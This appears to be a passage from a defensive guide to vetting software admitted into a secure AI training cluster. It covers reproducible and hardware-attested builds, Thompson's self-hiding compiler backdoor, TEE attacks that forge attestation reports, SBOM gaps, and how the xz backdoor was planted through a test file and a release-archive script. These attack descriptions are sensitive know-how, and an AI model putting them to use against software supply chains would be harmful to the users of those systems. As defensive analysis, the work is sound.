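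Projects can do much better if they plan for rebuilding. The DevGuard security project rewrote its image builds with Nix so that every input is fixed in advance. It builds each image on GitHub's service and again on a German government platform, then checks that the digests match.

An organisation with enough engineers can instead build PyTorch from source on a machine it controls and install its own copy. It then doesn't need to match the published file, and an attack on the publisher's build platform can't affect that copy. But it has to keep the build running, and its own build machine becomes a target. It also can't do this for software whose source it doesn't have, such as much of the code that graphics-chip makers supply for their hardware.

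### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Rebuilding from source assumes that the build tools are not compromised. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed how a compromised compiler could defeat this method. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine code. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they use each version to compile the next.

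Thompson's malicious compiler alters two programs when it compiles them. When it compiles the program that checks passwords at login, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing malicious, but compiling it with the malicious compiler still produces another malicious compiler.

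Rebuilding the login program does not expose the backdoor if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because even independent rebuilders will reproduce the backdoor and get matching digests. In a 2026 paper summarised by Reproducible Builds, Muto and Suzaki similarly argue that a rebuild can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing. They suggest recording which files a build actually reads, an approach related to hardware-attested builds.

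The effort to get identical bytes makes this weakness worse. Debian's rebuilder installs the same tool versions as the original build because otherwise the digests would rarely match. If one of those tools was malicious, the rebuilder installs it too. Using a different tool protects better against this attack but rules out a simple comparison of digests. For pure-Python packages, this is a good trade. Staff can pack rowferry with an unrelated tool and compare the contents, which would reveal any changes made by a malicious packing tool on the project's side.

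In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a method he named diverse double-compiling, which checks whether a compiler matches its source. It uses the suspect compiler, A, its source code, S, and a second compiler, T, from a different origin. Below, T(S) means the program that T produces when it compiles S.

```
stage1 = T(S)
stage2 = stage1(S)
compare stage2 with A
```

The tester first confirms that A produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles S, then compiles S with T. The result, stage1, has different bytes from A because T translates code in its own way. But if A is uncompromised, A and stage1 come from the same source and so behave the same. When stage1 compiles S, it should therefore produce the same output as A did, which is an exact copy of A.

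Suppose instead that A contains Thompson's tricks. The tricks aren't in S, so compiling S with T shouldn't put them in stage1, and compiling S with stage1 shouldn't put them in stage2. Stage2 is therefore clean and doesn't match A.

T can be a poor compiler, or even a compromised one, as long as it compiles S correctly and contains no trick that targets A. To escape detection, an attacker would have had to plant the same trick in both compilers. The method also needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which is one more reason to want reproducible builds. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and to a deliberately corrupted compiler, where it exposed the corruption. The test can't detect a backdoor written openly in S, so someone still has to read the source.

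The other remedy is to avoid starting from an existing compiler. In bootstrapping, developers start from a program so small that a person can check it byte by byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool, then a simple compiler, then an old version of GCC, and eventually a modern one. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, has built its software this way since 2023 from a seed of 357 bytes. The seed still has to run on an existing computer and operating system, so users must still trust both.

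A rebuild can also start from a Unix shell, the program that runs typed commands. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026, presents pnut, a compiler that can build itself from readable source files using any standard Unix shell. Many unrelated versions of the shell exist, so a tester can start from several and check that they all produce the same compiler.

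### Three builders and one compiler

Some assumed figures show how much a shared tool matters. Suppose that three parties build a compiled library: the project's own build platform and two outside rebuilders. An attacker controls each of them with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and the gate admits the library only if all three digests agree. A malicious file gets through only if the attacker controls all three:

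```
0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125
```

If the gate requires both rebuilders to confirm the file, an attacker must compromise the project's platform and both rebuilders. With an independent 5% chance of compromising each, the chance of compromising all three is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000, compared with 5% if the gate relied on the platform alone. If the gate accepted confirmation from only one rebuilder, the attacker would need the platform and either rebuilder, and the chance would rise to 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²), about 0.49%. Staff will feel some pressure to relax the rule this way because rebuilds often fail even when nothing has been compromised.

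Now suppose that all three use the same copy of a compiler, and that the attacker has planted a backdoor in it with probability 0.01. The attacker succeeds either through the compiler or, if the compiler is clean, by controlling all three builders:

```
0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101
```

The chance is now about 1%, about 80 times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the compiler. Adding a fourth builder with the same compiler would only reduce it from 1.012% to 1.001%.

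Giving one rebuilder a different compiler would break the comparison, since honest results would no longer match. But that rebuilder can bootstrap its own copy of the same compiler from a small seed. If both copies are clean they are identical, and so is everything they produce. Suppose that the attacker has independently corrupted this second copy, again with probability 0.01. The attacker now has to defeat the two builders that share the first copy and also the one with its own:

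```
(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05²) × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0007
```

This is about 0.07%, roughly a fourteenth of the risk with one shared compiler, and it took no extra builders.

The weak point in the arithmetic is its assumption that the builders would be compromised independently. A state that wants to get one file into one cluster will target all three, and if it can break into one, it can probably break into the others. Rebuilders also share more than compilers. If two of them rent machines from the same cloud company or run the same rebuilding software, a single break-in may be enough to control both, so the gate's staff should count them as closer to one rebuilder than two.

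## Can a hardware-attested build replace a rebuild?

A hardware-attested build runs once, inside a protected part of a processor, and the processor signs a report that links the source to the finished artifact. The gate's staff can check the report in seconds. They don't need a second builder or a build that gives the same bytes twice, so the method also works for compiled packages that rebuilders can't reproduce. But they have to trust the company that made the processor.

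Rowferry 2.4.1 hardly needs a hardware-attested build, because it is plain Python. Suppose its maintainers rewrite the slowest part in a compiled language for version 3.0, and outside rebuilders never reproduce the published bytes.

### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

Build platforms commonly run each project's build in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one, the host. Anyone who controls the host can normally read and change everything inside the virtual machine, so a platform attacker could alter rowferry's build.

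A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a virtual machine's memory from the host's software. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the host's software never gets, and it detects changes that this software makes from outside. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. The host can still refuse to start the virtual machine or shut it down before the build finishes.

This isolation would be useless if the host could start the virtual machine with altered software, so the processor also measures the software at launch. It starts with one digest and updates it for each component:

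```
new measurement = H(old measurement, digest of component)
```

*Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that measures components including the firmware, the core of the operating system with its start-up settings, and the program that manages the build. Changing any of these components, or the order in which they load, changes the final measurement.

Software inside the virtual machine can then ask the processor for a signed report containing the measurement, the processor's firmware version, and a 64-byte field that the software fills in. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that each AMD chip signs with its own key, and a chain of certificates connects this key to AMD's root key. A verifier who trusts AMD's root key can conclude that a genuine AMD chip launched exactly the measured software. The measurement covers only the launch, so it is not evidence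 of what happened inside the virtual machine afterwards.

### One attested build of rowferry

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), at the universities of Cambridge and Linz, designed and tested such a system in *Attestable Builds*. Rowferry 3.0 would go through it like this:

1. The host starts a fresh virtual machine from a public image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small trusted program inside, which the researchers call the enclave client, starts a sandbox, a confined area for code that nobody has vetted.
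3. The sandbox downloads rowferry's source and build instructions and reports the commit's hash to the enclave client. The client accepts this hash only once, before any of rowferry's own code runs.
4. Rowferry's build runs in the sandbox as it would anywhere else.
5. The sandbox reports the digest of the finished artifact.
6. The enclave client gets a hardware report that covers the image's measurement, the commit and the artifact's digest.
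7. The build publishes the report with the artifact, the host adds it to a transparency log, and the virtual machine is destroyed.

Kettle, an open-source build tool from Confidential.ai, puts the same facts into an ordinary SLSA provenance record, along with the digests of the dependencies and compilers. It then puts the record's digest in the 64-byte field, so the processor's signature covers the whole record and the build platform needs no signing key of its own.

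For a Kettle build, the gate's verifier would make these checks:

```
signature on the report    chains to AMD's or Intel's root key
measurement                is on the staff's list of approved images
firmware version           is recent enough
SHA-256(provenance)        = first 32 bytes of the 64-byte field
SHA-256(archive)           = artifact digest in the provenance
repository and commit      match what the staff expect for rowferry
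```

The last check is as necessary here as for any other provenance record, because the hardware will also sign a genuine report for an attacker's modified copy of rowferry.

### Why the build needs a sandbox

A build runs whatever code the project and its tools contain. The TEE protects the virtual machine from the host, but it doesn't protect programs inside it from each other. The processor signs whatever the software inside puts in the report's 64-byte field. If a malicious build tool took over the virtual machine, it could request a report on a false record, and the measurement would still be correct because the processor took it before the tool ran. TanStack's release job had a similar weakness, since any code in the job could reach the identity token.

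Hugenroth and colleagues use the sandbox to isolate the build from the enclave client. They would prefer a second hardware barrier inside the first, but current processors don't generally offer one. The sandbox is software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can escape.

Kettle doesn't have an inner sandbox yet. Arko and Asad plan to add one, but say that the cryptographic evidence holds without it. They also say that Kettle meets SLSA Level 3, partly because the signing key stays in the processor, where build code can't reach it. But build code that controls the virtual machine doesn't need the key if it can request a signature from the processor. Until Kettle has the sandbox, staff should treat its records as good evidence that a malicious host didn't tamper with a build, but weaker evidence that no one hijacked the build itself.

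### Who vouches for the first image?

Staff can use the attested measurement only if they know which software produces it. If they take the expected value from an attacker's website, the attacker's image will pass the check. They could accept an image that came from an earlier attested build, but that build also started from an image that needs checking, and so on back to the first one.

Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend a reproducible build for the first image, starting from as little existing code as possible. Independent parties can then build the image and calculate the measurement that a genuine one should give. The researchers didn't do this for their own prototype, but Kettle's developers publish a reproducible image with each release. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for checking private software, similarly requires that the builder be open source and reproducible,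 or that its developers publish the program itself.

Making the build image reproducible is a much smaller job than making every package reproducible, because one image can build thousands of packages. However, if the image contains a backdoored compiler like Ken Thompson's, the attestation report will be accurate even though the resulting program is backdoored. The measurement still identifies the image, so if someone later discovers the backdoor, staff can find every artifact built with that image.

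### Eleven projects and their build times

Hugenroth and colleagues built 11 projects with their system. Five were Debian packages that still didn't build reproducibly, including the text editor Neovim. The others included the Linux kernel and Clang, a large and widely used compiler. No project needed changes to its source code, and moving an existing GitHub workflow to the system typically requires changing fewer than ten lines.

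The researchers compared builds in an ordinary sandbox on the host with builds inside the protected environment, where they tried both a standard sandbox and a hardened one that intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system.

| Build | On the host | Protected, standard sandbox | Protected, hardened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neovim, compilation only | 185 seconds | 167 seconds | 312 seconds |
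| Clang, compilation only | 54 minutes | 63 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All 11 projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |

Starting the protected environment added another 42 seconds on average, which a build service could avoid by keeping some environments ready. Neovim probably compiled faster inside because the environment keeps all its files in memory.

Where build hijacking is expected, the hardened sandbox is worth its 62% extra overhead, which is small compared with the engineering time it takes to make a difficult package reproducible.

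These measurements come from Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. Amazon both runs the cloud and makes the hardware that signs the reports, so a build there still depends on Amazon, even if it doesn't require trust in the build service that rents the machines. Kettle uses AMD and Intel chips, which separate the two roles, but Arko and Asad give no performance figures for it.

Few secure environments will receive hardware attestation reports with incoming software soon. In December 2025, the build service garnix ran what may have been the first hardware-attested build for the package system Nix, according to *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025).

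### The six attackers again

| Attacker | What an attested build of rowferry 3.0 would show |
|---|---|
| File swapper | The archive's digest doesn't match the record |
| Credential thief | No report, or one for the wrong repository, unless the thief can also change rowferry's source |
| Build hijacker | Often nothing wrong, though the record may list the tool that the hijacker changed |
| Platform attacker | A wrong measurement or no valid report, unless the attacker defeats the hardware |
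| Malicious maintainer | Nothing wrong |
| Insider at the gate | Nothing useful, because the insider can ignore the evidence |

An attested build helps most against an attacker who controls the build platform. Hugenroth and colleagues argue that it would have exposed the SolarWinds attack through a changed measurement or a failed report. They also checked a model of their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols. It found no way to change the source, artifact or image undetected, but this result depends on the hardware working as specified.

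An attested build is worse than a rebuild at catching an attacker who has hijacked the build, because it produces no second artifact to compare. Its fresh virtual machine would keep out a poisoned cache like TanStack's unless the project's build instructions load that cache from elsewhere. If they do, the package will be malicious even though the hardware's signed report is accurate.

Neither a hardware-attested build nor a rebuild makes the source harmless. Kettle checks dependencies against digests the project fixed in advance, so nobody can swap one unnoticed. But if the project itself chose a malicious version, Kettle builds with it and records its use.

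### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken attestation hardware several times since 2025 by placing a small device between a server's processor and its memory. The device for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that its developers used it to extract secret keys, in some cases the ones that sign attestation reports on fully updated machines. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, also extracted secrets. Both attacks worked because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that only a change to the hardware can fix this. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that makes memory discard new data so that the processor keeps using old data. The researchers could use it to forge reports on Intel's TDX. The attacker needs control of the server as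 well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because it doesn't design SEV-SNP to resist physical attacks (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

A physical attack can get a false report past a gate even when the real build runs in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* points out that guards make it hard to fit a device to that machine. But an attacker can buy a server, extract its signing key at home, and sign a report for a build that never happened. A gate that accepts reports from any genuine chip would accept it. Staff can prevent this by accepting reports only from listed chips in buildings they have reason to trust. They then depend on the operator again, at least to keep its own technicians from tampering with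 the machines.

Some attacks don't need physical access. Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root secret from Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP server chips. With that secret, an attacker can forge attestation reports for any firmware version. XCA's *Mior* (2026), one of a series of published attacks on SEV-SNP, shows that a malicious host can change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid reports. These results weaken the claim that nobody has to trust the platform's operator.

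Attacks that steal a chip's signing key also weaken the reassurance that Hugenroth and colleagues offered in 2025. The researchers pointed out that many attacks that only leak data don't matter, because builds need integrity more than secrecy, and that an attacker has to be active while the build is running. A stolen signing key is an exception on both counts, because the thief can use it to forge reports at any time. The researchers also expected verifiers to reject reports from outdated firmware, but on a Milan chip a forger can claim the latest version. As a last resort, they proposed revoking every artifact from the broken hardware and rebuilding on newer machines. That works for most software, but a compromised data loader may already have corrupted a training run.

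An SL5 attacker can easily afford a $1,000 device, so a gate shouldn't admit software to the enclave based on one hardware report alone. The staff should also refuse all reports from Milan chips.

In the working draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track*, the top level requires hardware to attest the environment before the build starts. The draft accepts the risk of physical attacks and trusts all the software in the image, as well as the platform's control software, which sends the build its instructions. The label would therefore not mean that a build was protected against everyone at the platform.

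### When a gate should prefer an attested build

For pure-Python packages like rowferry 2.4.1, rebuilding and comparing the contents is better. It needs no special hardware, and a reviewer can read any differences.

For compiled code that doesn't reproduce, a hardware-attested build is usually a stronger option than an ordinary provenance record. An attacker who controls the build platform can forge an ordinary record, but must also break the hardware to forge an attested one. An attested record also stays useful after a project's old dependencies have vanished from the internet and nobody can rebuild the release, although its signature has the same long-term weakness as other elliptic-curve signatures.

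Hardware-attested builds also suit closed-source software, which outsiders can't rebuild. A maker of graphics chips could build its driver in a TEE and publish a digest of the source without releasing the source. An independent auditor could read that source and sign a statement about the same digest. The gate's staff would have to trust the auditor's judgement, but they would know that the driver came from the code the auditor read.

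Where a package does reproduce, hardware attestation and rebuilding work well together. Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the same reproducible build on protected hardware from several makers, such as AMD, Intel and Arm. If the digests all match, a forger would have had to defeat every maker's hardware, so staff don't need to decide which maker to trust. The attestation reports also show which image each builder used, so staff can see whether supposedly independent rebuilders share the same software.

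An organisation that compiles PyTorch for its own cluster could also use attested builds. It owns the servers, so it can list the exact chips it accepts and control physical access to them. An administrator with full control of the build server's software would then have to break the chip's protection to change PyTorch unnoticed.

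## What does a software bill of materials add?

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Signatures, provenance records and rebuilds help staff judge one artifact when it arrives. An SBOM is most useful months later, when someone discovers that a component is dangerous and the gate's staff need to find which admitted artifacts contain it.

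### What the list contains

Suppose that rowferry 2.4.1 uses shardzip, an invented library that unpacks compressed training data. The entry for shardzip in rowferry's SBOM might include these four lines:

```
"name":    "shardzip",
"version": "1.8.0",
"purl":    "pkg:pypi/shardzip@1.8.0",
"hashes":  [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b7e2...40cd"}]
```

The third line is a package URL, a standard identifier that combines the registry, name and version. The fourth gives the digest of the exact file. Another part of the SBOM records each component's dependencies, so a reader can see that rowferry needs shardzip and that shardzip needs other libraries.

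The extract is in CycloneDX, a format from the security non-profit OWASP. The other widely used format is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. The two hold much the same information in different layouts. For example, SPDX lists the main program alongside its dependencies, while CycloneDX describes it in a separate section. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) advises organisations to accept either. The US cybersecurity agency published this guidance in July with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from 13 other countries.

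### Three ways to make one

| Source of the list | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Declared dependencies, before the build | Exact versions, if the project declares only a range, and anything the build adds |
| The build itself | Files that a script copies or downloads without a package manager |
| A scan of the finished artifact | Build tools, and components that have lost their labels |

Rowferry's archive doesn't contain shardzip. The project declares only that it needs shardzip 1.5 or later, and an installer picks a version when someone installs rowferry. A list made from the declaration would lack the exact version, and so would a list made during rowferry's build unless the build installed shardzip. The gate's staff determine the version when they choose which files to carry into the cluster, so they should make their own list from those files. Many projects also keep a lockfile,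 which records the exact version of every dependency, including indirect ones.

Scanning the finished artifact is more useful for container images, which arrive with their components inside. Most scanners look for package manager records, so they can miss anything added another way. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images from the public registry Docker Hub. The analysis found that 51% of the images contained manually installed packages, and that well-known SBOM generators missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

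Other components lose their identifying names during packaging. A JavaScript bundler can merge dozens of libraries into one file, and a Java build can rename the classes it copies from another project. The code still runs, but a scanner that searches for package names won't find it. Reddypalle and colleagues found 57 plugins for Jenkins, a program that automates software builds, in which a bundled library's version differed from the declared one.

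Their own tool, Darkfiles, instead starts with every file in the artifact and flags security-relevant files that no package record accounts for. In the image for acme.sh, a program that obtains website certificates, it found a GitHub token that could be used to change a project's source. A gate could run a similar comparison on container images and have someone review any unexplained files.

### Different generators, different lists

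Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured how many of its packages each generator listed.

| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

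The low JavaScript figures are mostly because Syft and Trivy choose to leave out many development dependencies, the packages that a project's programmers need but its users don't. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that users need and none of the 4,930 that only developers need. Leaving them out is reasonable for software that is already built, but a gate that compiles software itself also runs the build tools, which attackers target too. Syft is also inconsistent, since it included development dependencies in projects that used other package managers.

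The results were much worse without a lockfile. Syft and Trivy produced an empty list, which someone could easily mistake for a package with no dependencies. On Rust projects, cdxgen found 3.2% of the packages. It did better on JavaScript projects, but only because it tried to install the dependencies to identify them. The staff should allow that only on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

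Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, compared six generators of software bills of materials on 3,287 GitHub projects. For each pair, they divided the number of packages that both listed by the length of the longer list. The average overlap was 7.8% for C and C++ projects, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. A year later, with newer versions of all six, the averages were slightly lower.

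Disagreement between the lists doesn't show which one is right, so Wang and colleagues also checked 100 Python projects by hand and found 660 dependencies. The best generator, GitHub's, found 58.5% of the dependencies, but it produced a usable list for only 36 of the projects. Cdxgen found 43%.

Lockfiles probably explain most of the apparent contradiction between cdxgen's results in the two studies. Prado and colleagues gave every project a lockfile, whereas 74.4% of the dependencies that Wang and colleagues found by hand had no stated version. A gate can recreate the more favorable conditions of the Prado study by always working from exact versions. Both studies used source repositories, so neither measured how well the generators scan finished artifacts.

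The staff at the gate also have to trust the program that generates a bill of materials. The compromise of the scanner Trivy led to the theft of LiteLLM's publishing token, so the staff should check a generator as carefully as anything else they admit.

### Finding every copy of a bad component

Suppose that the staff keep the list for every artifact they admit, and that in March somebody reports malicious code in shardzip 1.8.0. The staff search their lists for its package URL:

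```
pkg:pypi/shardzip@1.8.0

rowferry 2.4.1      enclave         needs it directly
evalkit 0.9.3       outer network   needs it through rowferry
trainer image 118   enclave         contains a copy
```

The SBOMs let the staff withdraw all three artifacts within minutes. Without them, the staff would have to open every artifact and might overlook evalkit, which doesn't mention shardzip anywhere. They then need the cluster's installation records to find out which machines ran the code, because an SBOM covers only what an artifact contains. Because shardzip was malicious, they have to treat those machines as compromised and consider whether any training run that used them is still trustworthy. If shardzip had merely been flawed, they could have installed a fixed version when convenient.

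The search can fail if the lists use different names for the same component. One JavaScript project in the study by Prado and colleagues had installed a package called @hot-loader/react-dom under the shorter name react-dom. Syft listed the real name, while cdxgen and Trivy listed the short one. For a dependency taken from a GitHub copy, one generator gave the version number, another the commit and the third a web address. A search for only one of these would have missed the dependency in the other two lists.

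Searching by digest avoids the naming problem, because shardzip's file has the same digest whatever a generator calls it. But only cdxgen recorded digests, for about 98% of components, while Syft and Trivy recorded none. A digest also won't match if a build has merged shardzip's code into another file. The 57 Jenkins plugins are harder to check, because a list made from their declared versions could show a safe version while the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

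CISA says that if an SBOM doesn't list a component, the recipient should be able to conclude that a vulnerability in that component doesn't affect them. That is a reasonable goal, but the studies show that few SBOMs are complete enough today to justify the conclusion. A match is good evidence that the gate has a problem. When there is no match and the component is dangerous, staff should also search the stored artifacts for the component's files.

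### Which matches matter?

Many matches turn out to be harmless. Suppose shardzip has an ordinary flaw in the function that downloads archives from the web, but rowferry uses shardzip only to open local files. Rowferry's maintainers can publish a statement in the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format. The statement names the product and the vulnerability and gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement usually includes a reason, such as that the product never runs the vulnerable code. The staff's search program can read these statements and move the harmless matches down the list. Companies can also deliver this information in CSAF, a broader format for security advisories.

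A VEX statement is only as reliable as its author's analysis. Rowferry's maintainers may be right that rowferry is not affected, but an engineer in the enclave might call shardzip directly. Someone who steals a maintainer's account could also publish a false "not affected" statement to keep a vulnerability open. For software in the enclave, staff should use the statement to postpone reviewing a match, not to delete the match. VEX offers little assurance about malicious components, because malicious code may run on installation even if rowferry never uses the part that contains it.

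The tools that apply VEX statements are immature. Reddypalle and colleagues cite a comparison of container scanners that support VEX, which found little overlap among the scanners' results.

### Comparing two releases

The staff can also compare the list for a new release with the list for the one they already have. For rowferry, the comparison might show this:

```
              2.4.0     2.4.1
shardzip      1.8.0     1.8.0
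columnkit     3.1.0     3.1.2
quickhash     (none)    0.0.4
```

The update to columnkit, another invented library, is routine, though the new version has to pass the gate separately. Quickhash needs an explanation, so the staff look for the commit that added it, the maintainers' stated reason, and the places where rowferry's code uses it. A new dependency that no code uses is a strong warning sign, since it may be there only to run something on installation. If nobody can explain quickhash, the staff hold rowferry 2.4.1 and stay on 2.4.0.

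This check would have flagged the March 2026 Axios release that pulled in a malicious dependency. It takes little effort and works for packages that have no provenance. It would miss malicious code that an attacker puts in rowferry's own files, because that adds no component and the two lists would look the same.

The staff have to make both lists with the same version of the same generator. Wang and colleagues ran each generator's 2024 and 2025 versions on the same projects, and for Python the old and new lists agreed on only 47% of packages on average. If rowferry had 40 components and the staff compared a list from last year with one from this year's generator, they might have to explain 21 differences caused only by the generator update. They can avoid this by keeping the archive of 2.4.0 and making a new list from it whenever they update the generator. They should also use one format,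 because some generators collect different data for SPDX and for CycloneDX.

### A correct list of poisoned parts

An SBOM is weak evidence that software is intact. An attacker who hijacks the build and can change rowferry's archive can usually also change the SBOM that the build produces, leaving out quickhash. The SolarWinds malware added no component, so even an accurate SBOM could have looked normal.

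Attackers can also exploit generators without touching the build. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes "parser confusion", in which an attacker writes an unusual dependency file that the generator and the installer may read differently. The installer can then fetch a package the generator doesn't list.

Even an accurate software bill of materials (SBOM) can't show that a component is malicious if nobody has reported it yet. On the morning of 24 March 2026, an SBOM that listed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases would have been correct. It became useful for finding those releases once PyPI and others had announced which ones were malicious.

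### What a signature on the list changes

CISA's minimum elements now include the signature of the SBOM's author. The signature stops a file swapper from removing quickhash from the list undetected on its way to the gate. It doesn't show that the original list was accurate or complete, and CISA leaves both outside the minimum elements. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes the same point about signed evidence in general.

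So it matters who signs the list. If rowferry's release job makes and signs it, someone who hijacks the build may be able to sign a false one. If the gate's staff make the list in the staging area and sign it with the gate's key, an attacker at rowferry can't edit it, though the generator could still miss a well-hidden component. Either way, the list should include the digest of rowferry's archive, for the same reason that a provenance record does.

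Having both the maintainers' list and the gate's own list is better than having either alone. The maintainers know about code they copied into the project by hand, which a scanner may miss, and the gate's list doesn't depend on their honesty. Staff can ask about any differences between the two lists.

### What the rules require

The 2026 minimum elements replace a US set from 2021. New fields include each component's digest and licence, the name of the generator, and whether the author made the bill of materials before, during or after the build. The 2021 minimum covered only top-level dependencies, while the new one also covers indirect dependencies. Authors should issue a new bill of materials for every release and distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. CISA's guidance is voluntary, and existing tools don't fully support it. None of the three generators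 that Prado and colleagues tested filled in the supplier of any component, although the 2021 version already included that field.

US government purchasing rules have become looser. On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), which cancelled two earlier memos and called the first "unproven and burdensome". Agencies previously had to obtain a standard form in which software producers vouched for their own practices (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Each agency now sets its own rules and can choose whether its contracts require an SBOM on request.

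The European Union is moving the other way. From 11 December 2027, its Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for products with digital elements, in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. Products already on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The Act's duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

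The Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish their SBOMs, and a list of top-level dependencies would often leave out the component staff are searching for. An organisation that buys closed-source software for its cluster, such as drivers for graphics chips, should therefore have its contract require a full list of components, with digests, for every release and a prompt correction whenever the supplier finds a mistake.

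## What if the maintainer is the attacker?

Signatures, provenance records, rebuilds and component lists help the gate's staff check whether a file is what rowferry's maintainers meant to release. They help much less if a maintainer means to release something harmful.

A second login factor may keep out a thief who has a maintainer's password, but even strong login doesn't stop a malicious maintainer, because it only confirms that the right person logged in. A maintainer whose account was stolen can also notice a strange release and warn people. When the maintainer is the attacker, there may be nobody else to raise the alarm.

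People can become malicious maintainers in several ways. SLSA's *Source integrity threats* gives the example of an author who sold a popular extension to a buyer who then made it secretly mine bitcoin on users' machines. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) points out that bribing an existing maintainer may cost less than creating a new one. In the best-documented case, the attacker joined a project as a volunteer and worked on it for more than two years.

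### How Jia Tan joined xz

XZ Utils, or xz, is a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change on 29 October 2021. More followed, and Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022.

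That April an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that changes took too long. Another, Dennis Ens, joined in, and by June both were pressing Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that health problems had limited what he could do, and by the end of the month he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes, since many of their email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet.

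By the end of 2022 Tan could put changes into the repository directly. A co-maintainer didn't need anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023 Tan built their first release and became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software by feeding it unusual input. In June an account named Hans Jansen contributed a feature that lets liblzma choose between versions of a function while a program starts. The backdoor later used this feature to take control. In July Tan switched the feature off in OSS-Fuzz's test builds, giving a technical reason that may have been genuine.

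Tan did a lot of useful work. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) classified every line Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than code. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. The rest looked like the work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

### One half in the repository, one half in the archive

On 23 February 2024 Tan added the backdoor to the public repository, in scrambled form, inside files that looked like test data. A compression library needs damaged and unusual archives for testing. A note in the folder, written long before Tan arrived, said that many of these files were handmade and had no source code. Anyone reviewing the change would have seen new unreadable files alongside the existing ones.

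The hidden code did nothing without a trigger, which Tan never put in the repository. Projects like xz add generated build scripts to their release archives so that users need fewer tools. The trigger was an altered copy of one such script, which Tan included in the archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February. When a Linux distribution built xz from the archive, the script unpacked the hidden code and built it into liblzma.

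The target was sshd, the program through which administrators log in to servers remotely. The program doesn't use liblzma itself. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, which manages a system's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. On an affected server, anyone with one particular private key could run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on Debian test systems were using too much processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and warned the distributions privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release. By then Tan had published a second bad release, 5.6.1, partly to stop errors that the backdoor was causing on Red Hat's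 systems, and Hans Jansen had returned to ask Debian to adopt it.

The bad versions had mostly reached pre-release systems, and there is no evidence that the attacker ever used the backdoor. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into Tan's computer but thought this less likely, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

### The checks, one by one

Suppose that the gate had received the release archive of xz 5.6.1 in mid-March 2024.

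| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, from a current maintainer |
| Provenance | None, because Tan built the archive by hand |
| Rebuild from the release archive | Match |
| Rebuild from the repository | A different library, if the build met the backdoor's conditions |
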